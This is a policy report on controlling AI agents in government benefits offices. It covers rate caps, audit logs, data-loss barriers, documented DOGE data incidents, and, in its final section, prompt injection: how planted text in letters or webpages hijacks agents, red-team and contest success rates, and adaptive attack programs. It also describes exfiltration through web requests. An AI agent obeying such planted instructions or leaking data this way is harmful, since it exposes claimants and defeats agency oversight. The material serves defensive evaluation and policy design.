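A clerk who spends three minutes on each file can open 160 in an eight-hour day. An agent that makes ten queries a second, each returning one record, can retrieve 864,000 records in 24 hours, as many as 5,400 such clerks could open in a working day. The clerk and the agent could have the same access role, so a role that seems safe for a person may be dangerous for an agent, especially one that must read many people's files.

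NIST warns that agents can also try many routes to a goal, and may find forgotten credentials that give them more access. After an error message, an agent can make thousands more attempts before anyone looks at the log, whereas a person might give up or ask for help. At ten changes a second, an agent with the kind of write access that BFS corrected within a day could have attempted several hundred thousand changes in that time. Even with a token that expires after 15 minutes, it could reach 9,000 records.

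An agency can limit how quickly an agent acts and how much it can read or change in total. If the pension office normally makes 600 address changes a day, it could cap its agent at 100 an hour. A faulty agent that tried to make ten changes a second would then alter 100 records in its first hour instead of 36,000, giving staff a chance to notice and reverse the changes.

The office should count rows as well as queries toward the limit, because an agent that can retrieve 10,000 rows per query needs only 87 queries to reach 864,000 records. It should also set a combined limit for all its agents, because fifty agents capped at 100 changes an hour each could still alter 5,000 records in an hour. Reading needs its own limit, because staff can correct a wrong address but can't undo the copying of a file.

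Strict caps can delay legitimate work. After a hurricane, thousands of pensioners might need to change their addresses in the same week, and under a cap based on normal demand, some of their mail would keep going to damaged homes. The office could let a named official raise the cap for a few days, after which it would automatically return to its usual level. A patient thief could still stay below any reasonable cap. At 50 records a day, an agent would expose more than 18,000 people in a year, and it would need only one change to divert the driver's pension.

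## Audit logs and what they fail to record

A thief who reads 50 records a day stays below the cap on the agent's account, so the pension office would have to find him through its audit log, which records who did what in the system and when. A log doesn't block anything. It can reveal misuse only if the system recorded the right details, the office kept them and somebody reviewed them.

### What a useful entry contains

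A useful log entry records the account, the time, the action, its target and the result. For example, an entry might show that the account "mlopez" read the address on a bus driver's claim at 2:03 p.m. on December 1, and that the system allowed it.

If a log entry doesn't identify the claim a clerk opened, an investigator knows that she opened one but not whose. Entries also need to show whether each attempt succeeded, because failed attempts can be revealing. An agent that tries many routes to a goal would probably be refused repeatedly before it found one that worked. The clocks on different systems also have to agree, or the clerk may appear to have opened the claim before she signed in.

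Different parts of a system keep different logs. A sign-in log may show that a clerk connected at 8:55 a.m., but only the claims program or the database can record which of 40,000 claims she opened.

### Protecting logs from alteration

Anyone who can edit a log can remove the evidence of what they did. An agency can reduce this risk by promptly copying new entries to a separate server, or to storage that nobody can overwrite. It can also save a hash of a log file, which is a short string computed from the file's contents. If someone later changes even one character, recomputing the hash gives a different string. This reveals the change only if the person who made it can't also replace the saved hash.

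A hash can't reveal an event that the system never recorded. Staff therefore also need an alert when logging stops.

OMB's *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (2021), known as memo M-21-31, required agencies to restrict the logs to people with a job-related need and to record and review who opened them. These limits matter because a log of benefit claims can reveal who receives disability payments.

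### The 2021 rule and its replacement

OMB issued M-21-31 in August 2021, after hackers had entered several agencies through an update to network software from the company SolarWinds. The memo sorted logs by how useful they were for detecting attacks and gave agencies two years to collect all of them. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) reports how far 23 civilian agencies had got when that time ran out:

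| Tier | Logs required | Deadline | Agencies at this tier, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not effective | Some of the most critical logs missing | None | 17 |
| 1, basic | All the most critical logs | August 2022 | 3 |
| 2, intermediate | Logs of intermediate importance as well | February 2023 | 0 |
| 3, advanced | All required logs | August 2023 | 3 |

A gap in one bureau was enough to put a whole department at tier 0, so an agency at that tier could still have had logs. But M-21-31 did not require logs of database queries until tier 2. An agency at tier 1 might therefore have known who had signed in to a server but not what they had searched for in its database.

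Agencies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they lacked staff and had technical difficulties with logging. GAO recommended that 19 of them, including the Treasury, the Social Security Administration and the Office of Personnel Management, meet the logging requirements in full. By May 2026, none of the 19 had supplied enough evidence for GAO to close its recommendation.

That month OMB withdrew the rule. Its replacement is M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026). OMB said that keeping vast amounts of log data without a clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The poor results under the old rule partly support this, though weak enforcement might also explain them.

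The new memo shortens how long agencies must keep logs. M-21-31 generally required 12 months in easily searchable storage and another 18 months in cheaper storage. M-26-14 requires agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. If the driver discovered after 14 months that someone had read her file, the log entry might be gone, unless another records rule required the agency to keep it.

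M-26-14 is also inconsistent about how long logs must stay searchable. It sets a minimum of six months, but its table of maturity levels, which run from 0 to 4, lists only three months at level 3. Six months appears only at level 4, which agencies have no deadline to reach. Regular hashing of logs doesn't appear until level 3.

The deadlines are counted from August 2026, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released its technical guidance. Agencies' logging plans were due on November 18, according to Edwards (2026) of the trade site Executive Gov. By the same count, agencies must reach level 1 by mid-December, level 2 by mid-February 2027 and level 3 by early July.

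CISA's guidance focuses more on whether logs are usable than on how many an agency collects. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA warns that a log can be useless in an emergency if it arrives late, lacks key details or has been reduced to a summary. The guidance also includes tests agencies can use to check whether their logging has degraded.

Neither memo has a separate requirement for AI agents. M-26-14 requires logs that let staff determine "the identity used" for an operation. This works well when each person uses their own account, but a log can meet the requirement and still omit the person who requested the data or the program that fetched it.

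### The DOGE team member without an account

A DOGE team member whom GAO calls employee A had no account at BFS and looked over colleagues' shoulders. BFS's logs would show a staff member opening a record as usual, with no sign that someone else was watching.

The Treasury appointed employee A as a senior adviser on January 23, 2025, and also delegated to them the duties of the fiscal assistant secretary, the official who oversees BFS. The staff operating the keyboard would probably have found it hard to refuse a request from someone so senior.

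Emails document one thing that employee A received, a spreadsheet of payments that the US Agency for International Development had made over three days in January. Employee A had asked a BFS employee for the spreadsheet, which listed the names of more than 350 people and the amounts they received. BFS told a court that the data came from the Payment Information Repository, which wasn't among the systems BFS had opened to the other team member, employee B. If employee A had only looked at the same list on a colleague's screen, there might be no evidence of it.

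BFS may still be able to narrow down what employee A saw by checking which queries staff ran during the meetings and by interviewing the staff. GAO is still examining the question, but employee A had not replied to its interview request by April 2026.

GAO rated BFS's collection and review of logs as fully implemented, but it tested them only on employee B, who had an account. In that case, the logs showed when the mistaken write access occurred and helped GAO rule out any changes.

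A read-only account for employee A would have given BFS a much better record than no account. Withholding an account may have seemed cautious, and it did prevent employee A from changing payments directly. If an official must look at a colleague's screen, the system could require the colleague to enter the official's name and a reason before opening the data.

An AI agent that uses a clerk's login creates the same gap, since the log identifies the clerk's account, not the agent. The consequences could be worse, because the BFS staff knew what they had put on the screen. A clerk who gave an agent her login and left it unattended couldn't tell an investigator which claims the agent had opened. Neither Treasury audit reports an agent doing this, so the comparison is an inference from what happened with a person.

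### The allegations at the National Labor Relations Board

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) runs union elections and handles complaints of unfair labor practices. On April 14, 2025, Daniel Berulis, a member of its IT staff, told Congress that DOGE staff had arrived in March and unlawfully entered the agency's case management system. According to GAO, he also alleged that they had allowed potential foreign actors to take data.

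NPR published his account the next day. Berulis said the DOGE staff had wanted accounts whose activity would not be logged, and that someone had switched off monitoring tools and deleted records of access. He had also noticed a spike of about 10 gigabytes in data leaving the system. A board spokesman denied that the agency had given DOGE access and said its investigation had found no breach.

GAO later examined the period from April 16 to July 25, 2025. On April 16, the board agreed to take two General Services Administration employees as its DOGE team. They asked for access to all seven of the board's personnel systems. The board created network accounts for them on April 24 and approved access to two of the systems, but its officials said that neither employee collected a laptop or activated an account. GAO found no sign-ins in the sign-in logs.

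This is good evidence that those two people didn't use their accounts during those 14 weeks. It is of almost no use in assessing the allegations, because the period GAO reviewed began two days after Berulis went to Congress. GAO left the earlier period to the board's inspector general, who was still investigating in April 2026. The review also covered personnel systems, whereas Berulis had described access to case files. Checking two named accounts also wouldn't reveal someone using a different one.

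The board's officials told GAO that DOGE first contacted them on April 15. If they are right, the DOGE staff Berulis described could not have come to the board through any official arrangement they knew of. But GAO reported their statement without checking it against logs from March.

If someone deleted entries from an audit log, the lack of a record would not prove that nothing happened. Investigators would need evidence that the person could not easily have changed or deleted, such as log copies on another server or a network provider's traffic records. M-21-31 also required agencies to keep cloud billing data and records of changes to logging settings. A bill might confirm that a large amount of data had left, but not why, since a backup could cause a similar spike.

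The GAO review found other gaps in the records. The board deleted the two employees' system accounts in August 2025, so the auditors couldn't verify what permissions the accounts had. According to the board, one employee could create user accounts and purge documents in one of the personnel systems. For three other systems, the board received only spoken requests for access and had no record of the level the employees wanted. An agency should keep an account's permission history after deleting the account, especially if it belonged to an AI agent, which the agency might replace every few months.

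### What an agent's log has to add

Some agencies already expect logs to identify software as well as people. The U.S. Army's *Business System Application Layer Audit Log Policy* (2025) covers actions by people and "non-person" entities and links each transaction to a specific identity.

An agent's entry needs more than its name, however. If a clerk opens the wrong claim, a supervisor can ask her why. An investigator can question an agent too, but its answer may be a plausible guess, so the log should hold whatever someone would need to reconstruct the event. The two invented entries below record the same query, first by a clerk and then by an agent working for her:

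| Field | Clerk's query | Agent's query |
|---|---|---|
| Time | December 1, 2026, 14:03:22 | December 1, 2026, 14:03:22 |
| Identity | mlopez | address-agent-07, acting for mlopez |
| Action | Read | Read |
| Object | Claim 55-1043: name, claim number, address | Claim 55-1043: name, claim number, address |
| Result | Allowed | Allowed |
| Model version | None | Vendor model 4.1, November 12 release |
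| Instructions | None | Office instructions, version 12; task 8821, "update address from letter"; letter 30417 |
| Tool call | None | read_claim, claim 55-1043, three fields |
| Data returned | One row | One row, three values, with a hash |
| Approving person | None | mlopez approved task 8821 at 14:01:50 |

If the agent had simply used the clerk's login, the log would probably contain only the clerk's entry.

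Recording the model version lets the office trace a faulty update. If wrong addresses began to appear after November 12, staff could find every change the new release made. The logged instructions should include the letter as well as the clerk's request, because the letter might contain planted text that redirected the agent.

A tool call is the agent's request to another program, in this case to read a claim. The office should record each one, since an agent might report that it had checked the driver's file without mentioning the 40 others it opened first. The claims database or a program in front of it should write these entries, because an agent that writes its own log could leave out the actions an investigator needs to see.

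In the sample, one person approved the whole task. If the agent then changed the address, that change would need its own entry, naming anyone who approved it separately.

Recording the returned data in full would turn the log into a second copy of the claims database. The office could instead store the number of rows, the field names and a hash of the data. The hash would need a secret key, because a thief could otherwise recover a Social Security number from its hash by trying all one billion possible nine-digit numbers.

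In their concept paper for NIST, Booth and colleagues asked how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their "actions and intent". They also proposed tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from. Intent is the hardest of these to record reliably, because an agent's stated reason is more text from the model and may not match what caused the action. CISA sensibly advises treating the output of AI that analyzes logs as derived data, not as the authoritative record of an event. The same advice would suit an agent's explanation of its own actions.

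### Who reads the logs

A security operations center, the team that watches an agency's networks, usually monitors the agency's logs. At BFS, staff also review the payment systems' logs for signs of malicious use.

People can't read every log entry an agent generates. An agent that retrieved 864,000 records in a day would generate 864,000 entries if each read were logged separately. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each entry would need 300 eight-hour days to read them all. M-26-14 therefore calls for automated alerts, but at level 1 these can cover less than half of the minimum logging requirements.

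If each entry in an agent's log includes the task, software can flag any agent that opens a claim unrelated to it. This kind of alert is harder to build for human staff, because a clerk's log entry seldom shows why she opened a file. The alert would catch the thief's 50 records a day if they were unrelated to the agent's work, but not if he had forged a letter for each one.

If the alert takes a minute to reach someone, an agent making ten changes a second will already have made 600. The office could have the alert suspend the agent's account automatically, but a false alert could then delay legitimate address changes.

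### AI material that agencies must keep

Federal records law, like security rules, gives agencies a reason to keep logs. Agencies must preserve records of their decisions and activities, and may destroy them only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. The National Archives' August 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains how this applies to prompts, outputs and logs.

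Using an AI tool does not by itself create a federal record. The answer depends mainly on what the agency does with the material:

| Material | Likely status |
|---|---|
| A meeting summary that staff circulate | Federal record |
| Search results that nobody uses | Not a record |
| A chat history that an employee keeps to refresh her memory | Personal file |
| An audit trail of all employees' AI use that the agency merely stores | Not necessarily a record |
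| Part of that audit trail, once the agency captures it for an investigation | Federal record |
| A commercial model such as Gemini | Not a record |
| A model or code written for the agency | Federal record |

Records law does not require an agency to keep an audit trail that isn't a record, and a trail may become a record only when an investigation starts. By then the agency may have deleted it. M-26-14 would still require the agency to keep basic security logs for a year, but the minimum contents it sets for those logs do not include the instructions given to an AI agent.

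Agencies may also keep some AI records for only a short time. An agency may destroy a "transitory" record, one that it needs for less than 180 days and that has no financial or legal purpose, as soon as it no longer needs the record. It may destroy an "intermediary" record once it has created the record that follows from it. If the pension office treated an agent's instructions as intermediary and deleted them after the agent changed the driver's address, it would lose the best evidence of why the address changed.

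The guidance does give an agency grounds to keep more. It requires policies on AI material to protect the rights of people affected by the agency's actions and to allow proper scrutiny by Congress. It also suggests that staff who answer freedom of information requests may need to save the prompts they used to search for documents. However, its examples are mostly about chatbots and drafting, and the archives may issue more guidance as new uses emerge. If an AI agent changes benefits, an agency could choose to keep the full log until the deadline for appeals has passed.

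### Estonia's logs for citizens

In Estonia, people can check some of the logs of who has accessed their government data. Public bodies exchange data through a system called X-Road, which signs, time-stamps and logs their requests. The data tracker on the state portal shows people which institutions have looked up their information in participating databases, and the national health portal shows patients who has opened their medical records.

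Someone who finds an unexpected entry can ask the institution to explain it, or can complain to the Data Protection Inspectorate. Police officers and health workers have faced penalties for looking people up without a work reason. These cases are evidence that access logs can lead to enforcement, but they don't measure how much snooping the system deters, because an official who decides not to look leaves no entry.

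In the United States, the Privacy Act's accounting of disclosures leaves out access within the agency. A tracker like Estonia's could show the bus driver that access. Without one, she might not learn that an AI agent had been opening her claim until after her payment stopped. The agency would have to hide some entries temporarily, such as those from a genuine fraud investigation. The entries would also need to show whether the agent or the clerk opened the claim, or she would see only that someone at the pension office had.

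A tracker would have shown little about employee A. A person whose payment record employee A had viewed on a colleague's screen would have seen, at most, a lookup by BFS staff.

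## Stopping data from being copied or sent outside

A tracker like Estonia's might show the bus driver that someone had opened her claim, but by then a copy could be on a laptop or a company's server. Agencies therefore also use barriers meant to keep data from leaving. In early 2025, DOGE team members at BFS and SSA sent data past such barriers, and neither agency noticed at the time. No AI agent is known to have taken part in either case.

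### What each barrier checks

Data loss prevention software scans outgoing messages and files and blocks those that contain protected data. The simplest kind looks for patterns, such as nine digits grouped like a Social Security number. In a letter to the Senate Finance Committee's chairman, SSA commissioner Bisignano (2026) listed other things his agency monitors, including attachments over a certain size, words such as "sensitive", large uploads to websites, and repeated attempts to send a blocked email.

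| Barrier | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Data loss prevention | Scans the content, size and destination of outgoing files | Reworded information, files it can't decrypt, photos of a screen |
| Encryption | Makes a file unreadable without the key | Whatever a person with the key does next |
| Blocked websites and devices | Refuses certain web addresses or types of device | Sites nobody has listed, and data sent through permitted ones |
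| Isolated work area | Limits connections into and out of a group of computers | Misuse inside the area, and changes made by its administrators |
| Masked or synthetic data | Replaces real details, or whole records, with invented ones | Remaining details that identify someone in combination |

Encryption protects the driver's file if a thief steals the laptop it is on, but it can also hinder scanning, because a scanner without the key can't check whether an encrypted attachment contains her claim.

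Masking works well for developers who only need records in the right format. But someone could still identify a driver from her exact birth date, birthplace and parents' names, even if her name and Social Security number are masked. Fully invented records avoid most of that risk, but they can't be used to find real fraud.

### The emailed payment file

The spreadsheet that employee A got from BFS listed payments to over 350 people, including employees of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and private individuals. GAO traced how it left the Treasury:

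1. A BFS employee gave the file to employee A.
2. Employee A forwarded it from a Treasury email account to employee B's BFS account.
3. On January 30, 2025, employee B emailed it to two DOGE team members at the General Services Administration without BFS's approval.

The file had a password, but employee B included the password in the same email. Anyone who could read the message could open the file, so GAO treated it as unencrypted.

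BFS had data loss prevention software on its laptops, but had set it mainly to catch personal data going to nonfederal recipients. Officials said this was because employees send so much payment information every day. Staff also reviewed a daily report of outgoing emails that contained personal data, but the report left out emails to other federal agencies. BFS discovered the email only when it examined employee B's laptop after the employee resigned on February 6.

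Changing the recipient setting might not have been enough. GAO found that BFS also hadn't set the software to recognize information about payments to certain individuals or organizations. A list of names and amounts contains nothing that looks like a Social Security number, so the software might have let it through even to a private address.

Tighter permissions on employee B's own account would not have stopped the email either. The file came from a colleague, and employee B emailed it the day before BFS set up employee B's first account with access to payment data. To prevent this, BFS would have had to control the file itself, for example by requiring approval before anyone exported it from the payment database.

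The laptop's controls did block a USB storage device that employee B tried to connect. GAO couldn't determine what the device was for, and connecting one doesn't in itself break BFS's rules. Blocking devices is cruder than scanning content but more reliable, because the software doesn't have to recognize the data on them.

BFS considered the disclosure low risk because the list had no Social Security numbers, addresses or birth dates. That is fair for identity theft, but the list showed what some USAID employees had been paid, and nobody had approved sending it. BFS officials said they had discussed the matter with their privacy office by phone, but the privacy director has since retired, and they could not document whether the privacy officer agreed.

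Treasury lawyers told GAO that it would be infeasible to review every email that sends unencrypted payment information to another agency. They may be right if people have to review them, but GAO also gave BFS the option of blocking these emails automatically. BFS could exempt routine transfers between payment offices and hold the rest until a supervisor approves them.

### The copy of the Social Security number file

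Data can also end up outside an agency's normal controls without leaving its computers. In August 2025, SSA's chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged that this had happened to the Numident, the file on everyone who has received a Social Security number. *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (Government Accountability Project, 2025), his complaint to Congress, describes a live copy of the file in a cloud area that SSA rents from Amazon.

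According to the disclosure, a DOGE-affiliated employee asked for the area on June 10, 2025, for a project to improve how SSA exchanges data. By the next day, the request included full administrative control, which agency policy reserved for SSA's infrastructure staff. In a risk assessment, a career official rated the plan very high risk and warned that unauthorized access to the Numident would have a "catastrophic impact". The project's developers would be able to open services in the area to the public. The official recommended that they use no live data, work with the infrastructure staff, and get a security authorization.

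The Social Security Administration (SSA) granted administrative control by June 24. Officials still wanted to settle how to monitor the data, but the next day a DOGE-affiliated adviser approved copying live records instead of the sanitized data that developers normally use for testing. On July 15, SSA's chief information officer, Aram Moghaddassi, signed a provisional authorization. He judged that the business need outweighed the security risk and wrote, "I accept all risks associated with this implementation and operation."

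SSA denied the central allegation. Bisignano (2025) told the Senate Finance Committee that the location was a secured, continuously monitored server in the agency's cloud, which had historically stored this data. He said that SSA had never moved the Numident to a private cloud server, and that nobody had accessed or shared its data without authorization.

Borges and Bisignano disagree less than they seem to, since both place the data within SSA's Amazon service, and Borges warned of a risk but did not report a known theft. They disagree mainly over who controlled and monitored the area. Borges has the stronger case on control because he cites an SSA employee's confirmation that the infrastructure staff did not manage the two cloud accounts involved. Bisignano's letter addresses neither this point nor the July authorization. His claim about monitoring could still be true, since a security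 team can watch traffic around an area that someone else controls.

Leaving administrative control with the infrastructure staff would probably have been the best protection, because then neither a developer nor an AI agent using the developer's rights could have made the area public by mistake.

### The corrected court record

On January 16, 2026, the government corrected several statements it had made in the Social Security lawsuit. Swift (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs, forwarded the correction to the appeals court. In it, the government disclosed that members of SSA's DOGE team had shared data through links to Cloudflare, an outside company, from March 7 to 17, 2025. SSA had not approved Cloudflare to store its data and learned of the links only in a review that used records obtained in or after October 2025. The agency could not determine exactly what data the team had shared or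 whether the data was still on Cloudflare's servers.

While the team was using the links, SSA's chief information officer at the time swore that safeguards ensured no private or commercial servers "have been integrated with SSA systems". SSA maintains that this was accurate, and it may be literally true, because sending files through a link doesn't connect the outside server to SSA's network. But the statement didn't assure the court that data was staying inside SSA.

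The correction also covers an encrypted file that a DOGE team member emailed to the Department of Homeland Security on March 3, with copies to a senior DOGE adviser and a DOGE-affiliated employee at the Labor Department. SSA believes the file contained the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, but its technical staff haven't been able to open it. SSA also doesn't know whether the two people who received copies got the password. Agencies can avoid this problem by keeping a recovery key for encrypted files, or by holding back any attachment their scanner can't open.

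The correction does not mention the cloud copy that Borges described. The Cloudflare links were in use three months earlier and involved a different company. American Oversight's *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?* (2026), a newsletter from a group suing for SSA's records, is therefore wrong to suggest that the correction seemingly confirmed his allegations.

But the correction casts doubt on SSA's broader assurances. Whitehouse and Wyden (2026), two Democratic senators, point out that Bisignano repeated his denial of any unauthorized access to the Numident on January 6, ten days before the filing. SSA had already told the government's lawyers about its concerns on December 10. According to the filing, a DOGE team member searched the Numident on the morning of March 24, 2025, four days after a judge had ordered SSA to stop such access.

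In a February 2026 letter, Bisignano reported that SSA had searched its electronic records, reviewed a year of emails by its temporary DOGE-era staff and made forensic copies of hardware. SSA found no evidence that data had reached a political advocacy group that a DOGE team member had signed a data agreement with. Bisignano did not explain in the letter what had gone to Cloudflare.

In March, The Washington Post (2026) reported on a separate, anonymous complaint that a former DOGE software engineer had told coworkers at a new job that he had two restricted Social Security databases, at least one of them on a thumb drive. He denied it, and neither SSA nor his employer found evidence to confirm it. The agency's inspector general is investigating, according to Fowler, Joffe-Block and Bond (2026), in *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data*. SSA says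 it forces encryption on USB devices, which protects the data if someone loses a drive but doesn't stop a person who copied the data and knows the password from reading it.

The Fourth Circuit called the January admissions "alarming", according to *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2026). In July, the two senators were still asking whether SSA had completed a full forensic audit of the devices, accounts and outside services that DOGE staff had used.

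### Uploads to public chatbots

Employees can also send data outside while doing ordinary work. In January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only", and the uploads triggered several automated security warnings, according to SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT*.

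CISA blocks ChatGPT by default, but Gottumukkala had an exception. The agency said the exception was temporary and authorized, and that some other employees had one too. IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* reports that, according to the agency, he last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security reviewed whether the uploads had exposed government information, and Senator Grassley (2026) wrote to Gottumukkala about them in February.

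The block would have prevented the uploads, but the exception removed it. That left only the warnings, which evidently didn't keep the documents from reaching OpenAI. CISA could have allowed typed questions while blocking file uploads, although an employee could still have pasted in the text.

How much of an upload the vendor keeps depends on the service:

| Service | What the vendor receives | What the vendor keeps |
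|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot account | Everything the employee types or uploads | Usually the chat until the user deletes it, and often for a while afterward; the vendor may train on it unless the user opts out |
| Treasury's ChatGPT Enterprise | Everything the employee types or uploads | Files for 48 hours and chats for 30 days, with no training on either |
| USAi, the General Services Administration's chat service | Prompts and responses | Whatever the contract with each model provider allows; OMB's rules, where they apply, bar training without consent |
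| A model on the agency's own computers | Nothing | Nothing, though the agency may keep its own logs |

Running the model on the agency's own computers best protects the driver from vendors, but the chats stored there could become another collection of personal data that the agency has to guard.

### Barriers that would also hold for an AI agent

Content scanning is likely to work less well on AI agents than on people. An employee who takes a list usually sends it as a list, but an agent routinely summarizes and reformats what it reads, so the output may not match the scanner's patterns even if nobody meant to hide anything. Two other barriers look more promising because they don't need to recognize the data. That judgment is an inference from how the barriers work, since the accounts of the BFS and SSA cases include no test on an agent.

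One safeguard is a fixed list of permitted destinations, enforced by a firewall outside the model that refuses connections to any other address. An agent that changes pensioners' addresses might need to connect only to the claims database and a service that checks postal addresses. Even if a letter contained planted instructions to send the driver's file to a thief's server, the firewall would block the connection.

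The list has to be narrow. Employee B's email went to two government addresses, so a list that allowed all federal agencies would have let it through. Permission to read the web is also risky, because requesting a page sends information to whoever runs the site. A web address can typically hold about 2,000 characters, enough for 200 Social Security numbers with a separator after each. An agent that made ten requests a second could send out the numbers of 40,000 pensioners in 20 seconds while appearing only to read.

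The other barrier is to allow no outside connection while sensitive data is loaded. The pension office could let the agent read public guidance first, then cut the connection and load the driver's claim. After the agent had saved its work in the claims database, the office would erase the agent's working memory before reconnecting it. Otherwise, the agent could include the driver's details in its next web search. But an agent that needed to look something up online halfway through would have to start again.

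This rule is hard to follow if the model runs on a vendor's servers, because every prompt then requires an outside connection. The office would have to either run the model itself or allow connections to the vendor and rely on the contract to limit what the vendor keeps. In both cases, neither the agent nor the clerk using it should be able to change the connection rules. SSA's risk assessment raised a similar concern about developers who could open their own work area to the public.

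Data can still leave through the agent's legitimate output. A letter confirming the driver's new address could include a neighbor's bank details by mistake, and rules limiting the agent's connections would not prevent that. To reduce this risk, the office could have the agent fill in a standard letter with only her name, new address and the date of the change, and have the claims database check all three before the letter goes out.

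## Manipulated agents and the limits of human approval

An agent with only the permissions its task requires can still misuse them. If it enters the wrong address in a benefits claim, the claims database can confirm that an outgoing letter matches the claim, but not that the address is right. Agencies often respond by promising that a person will approve what the agent does. Human approval works best when there are few actions to approve and reviewers have time to check each one, which isn't how a large benefits office works.

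### How an agent with the right permissions goes wrong

An agent can make mistakes even when no attacker is involved. Suppose the driver writes that she will stay with her sister until January and then move to a new flat. An agent might misread the letter and record the sister's address as permanent. Another might enter the right address but also delete an old phone number from the claim, although nobody asked it to.

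Prompt injection manipulates an agent by placing instructions in the text it reads. A thief could put such instructions in a claim form or an invoice for their own gain. A pension office could test an agent before launch with a harmless version, such as a letter with an added line saying that whoever summarizes it should finish with the word "marigold". A clerk would find this odd and ignore it. If the agent's summary ends with "marigold", the agent has treated part of the letter as an instruction.

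*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains the cause. Most current agents receive the developer's instructions and the material they are working on as a single input. Nothing in that input firmly separates the office's instructions from text written by a stranger, so the model has to infer the difference from context. It usually succeeds, but an attacker can keep looking for wording that makes it fail.

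### How often planted instructions succeed

In tests published in January 2025, CAISI attacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an October 2024 model that had resisted such attacks better than most. The tests used AgentDojo, the simulated office and banking tasks that researchers later used to test Progent. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to write new attacks for this model, and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The success rate rose to 81 percent. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking simulations, so the attackers hadn't needed to know those settings in detail.

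The model is long out of date, but the gap between 11 and 81 percent is still the most useful result. A test that uses only known attacks measures how well a model resists those attacks, and is a much weaker guide to how well it would resist new ones written by a thief.

About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported on a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but with about 19,000 attempts per model, even one that failed only once in 10,000 attempts would probably have been caught. The large differences in resistance between models matter more to an agency choosing one, and the most capable models were not always the most resistant. Attacks that beat a resistant model also tended to work on less resistant ones, so a thief could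 develop an attack on one product and use it against another.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), researchers at Perplexity and two universities, report the newest figures in *BrowseSafe++*. They collected planted instructions from real webpages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. After several rounds of checks, they had 32,187 test cases built from these pages, which is good evidence that people outside laboratories are planting such instructions.

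When the researchers replayed the instructions they had found, agents followed them in roughly 0.5 to 4 percent of tasks, depending on the model. The researchers then built a program that rewrites an attack after each failure. Based on what the agent did, it changes the wording, format or position of the planted text, but not the rest of the page. With up to 64 tries per task, the program succeeded in 31 to 95 percent of tasks, with an average of 79 percent across the agents it attacked.

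This is a harder test than a pension office would usually face, because the program could see how the agent had behaved, reset everything and try again. A thief who sends forged letters learns only whether the pension arrived, and each failure may alert somebody. But if the office's agent ran on a model that anyone can rent, he could test his letters on that model before sending them. The low replay rates would then be a poor guide to his chances.

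### How small rates add up

If an attack has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who tries it 500 times has about a 99.3 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The chance that all 500 attempts fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 percent | 63 percent | 99.3 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent | 10 percent | 39 percent |
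| 0.01 percent | 0.01 percent | 1 percent | 5 percent |

*AgentCanary* (2026), which tested agents in working software environments, similarly found that the main threat from planted text is its persistence and scale, since moderate success rates add up as agents handle more material.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. When CAISI repeated each of five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. With independent attempts at 57 percent each, at least one success in 25 would have been practically certain. Some of the attacks presumably worked nearly every time and others hardly ever, so repeating them added less than the formula predicts. If an attacker sends the same forged letter 500 times, the chance that at least one succeeds may therefore be lower than 99.3 percent. An attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 500 letters.

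Ordinary mistakes are best measured by the number expected each day. An agent that proposes 5,000 changes a day and gets 0.5 percent of them wrong would propose 25 wrong changes a day, or more than 6,000 in a working year. The 0.5 percent is an assumption. Published error rates for agents doing this kind of government work are hard to find, so an office would have to measure its own.

Outside government, Anthropic's safety assessment of its Mythos 5.1 model reports that monitoring found overstepping in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions, and that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. At that rate, if each change took one completion, an agent making 5,000 changes a day would overstep less than once every two days. Such a low rate might be tolerable for address changes. But it counts only what the monitoring detected, and an agent that copies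 the wrong table could expose every claimant's data in a single completion.

### Filtering suspicious text

An office could have software scan each letter for planted instructions before the agent reads it. This is difficult because official correspondence is full of legitimate instructions, such as "Please send the form to my daughter", which the agent should pass on.

Chen and colleagues tested whether 16 models could tell attacked pages from otherwise identical clean ones. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general-purpose models, wrongly flagged about 14 percent of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only about 4 percent but, judging by its scores, missed around a fifth of the attacks. Two small detectors that the researchers trained for this task did better, wrongly flagging between 1 and 7 percent of clean pages. Perplexity has an interest in that result because it could use the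 detectors in its own product.

If those rates held for letters, an office that screened 600 address changes a day with GPT-6 Astra would have to check about 84 innocent ones by hand, or between 8 and 44 if it used the small detectors. The rates might well differ, because the researchers tested webpages. The missed attacks are a more basic problem, since the thief can keep revising his letter until it passes.

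Some models that detected a prompt injection when asked to look for one still followed it while carrying out a task. An office therefore can't assume from a model's high detection score that an agent using that model will resist injections.

### Keeping the letter away from the plan

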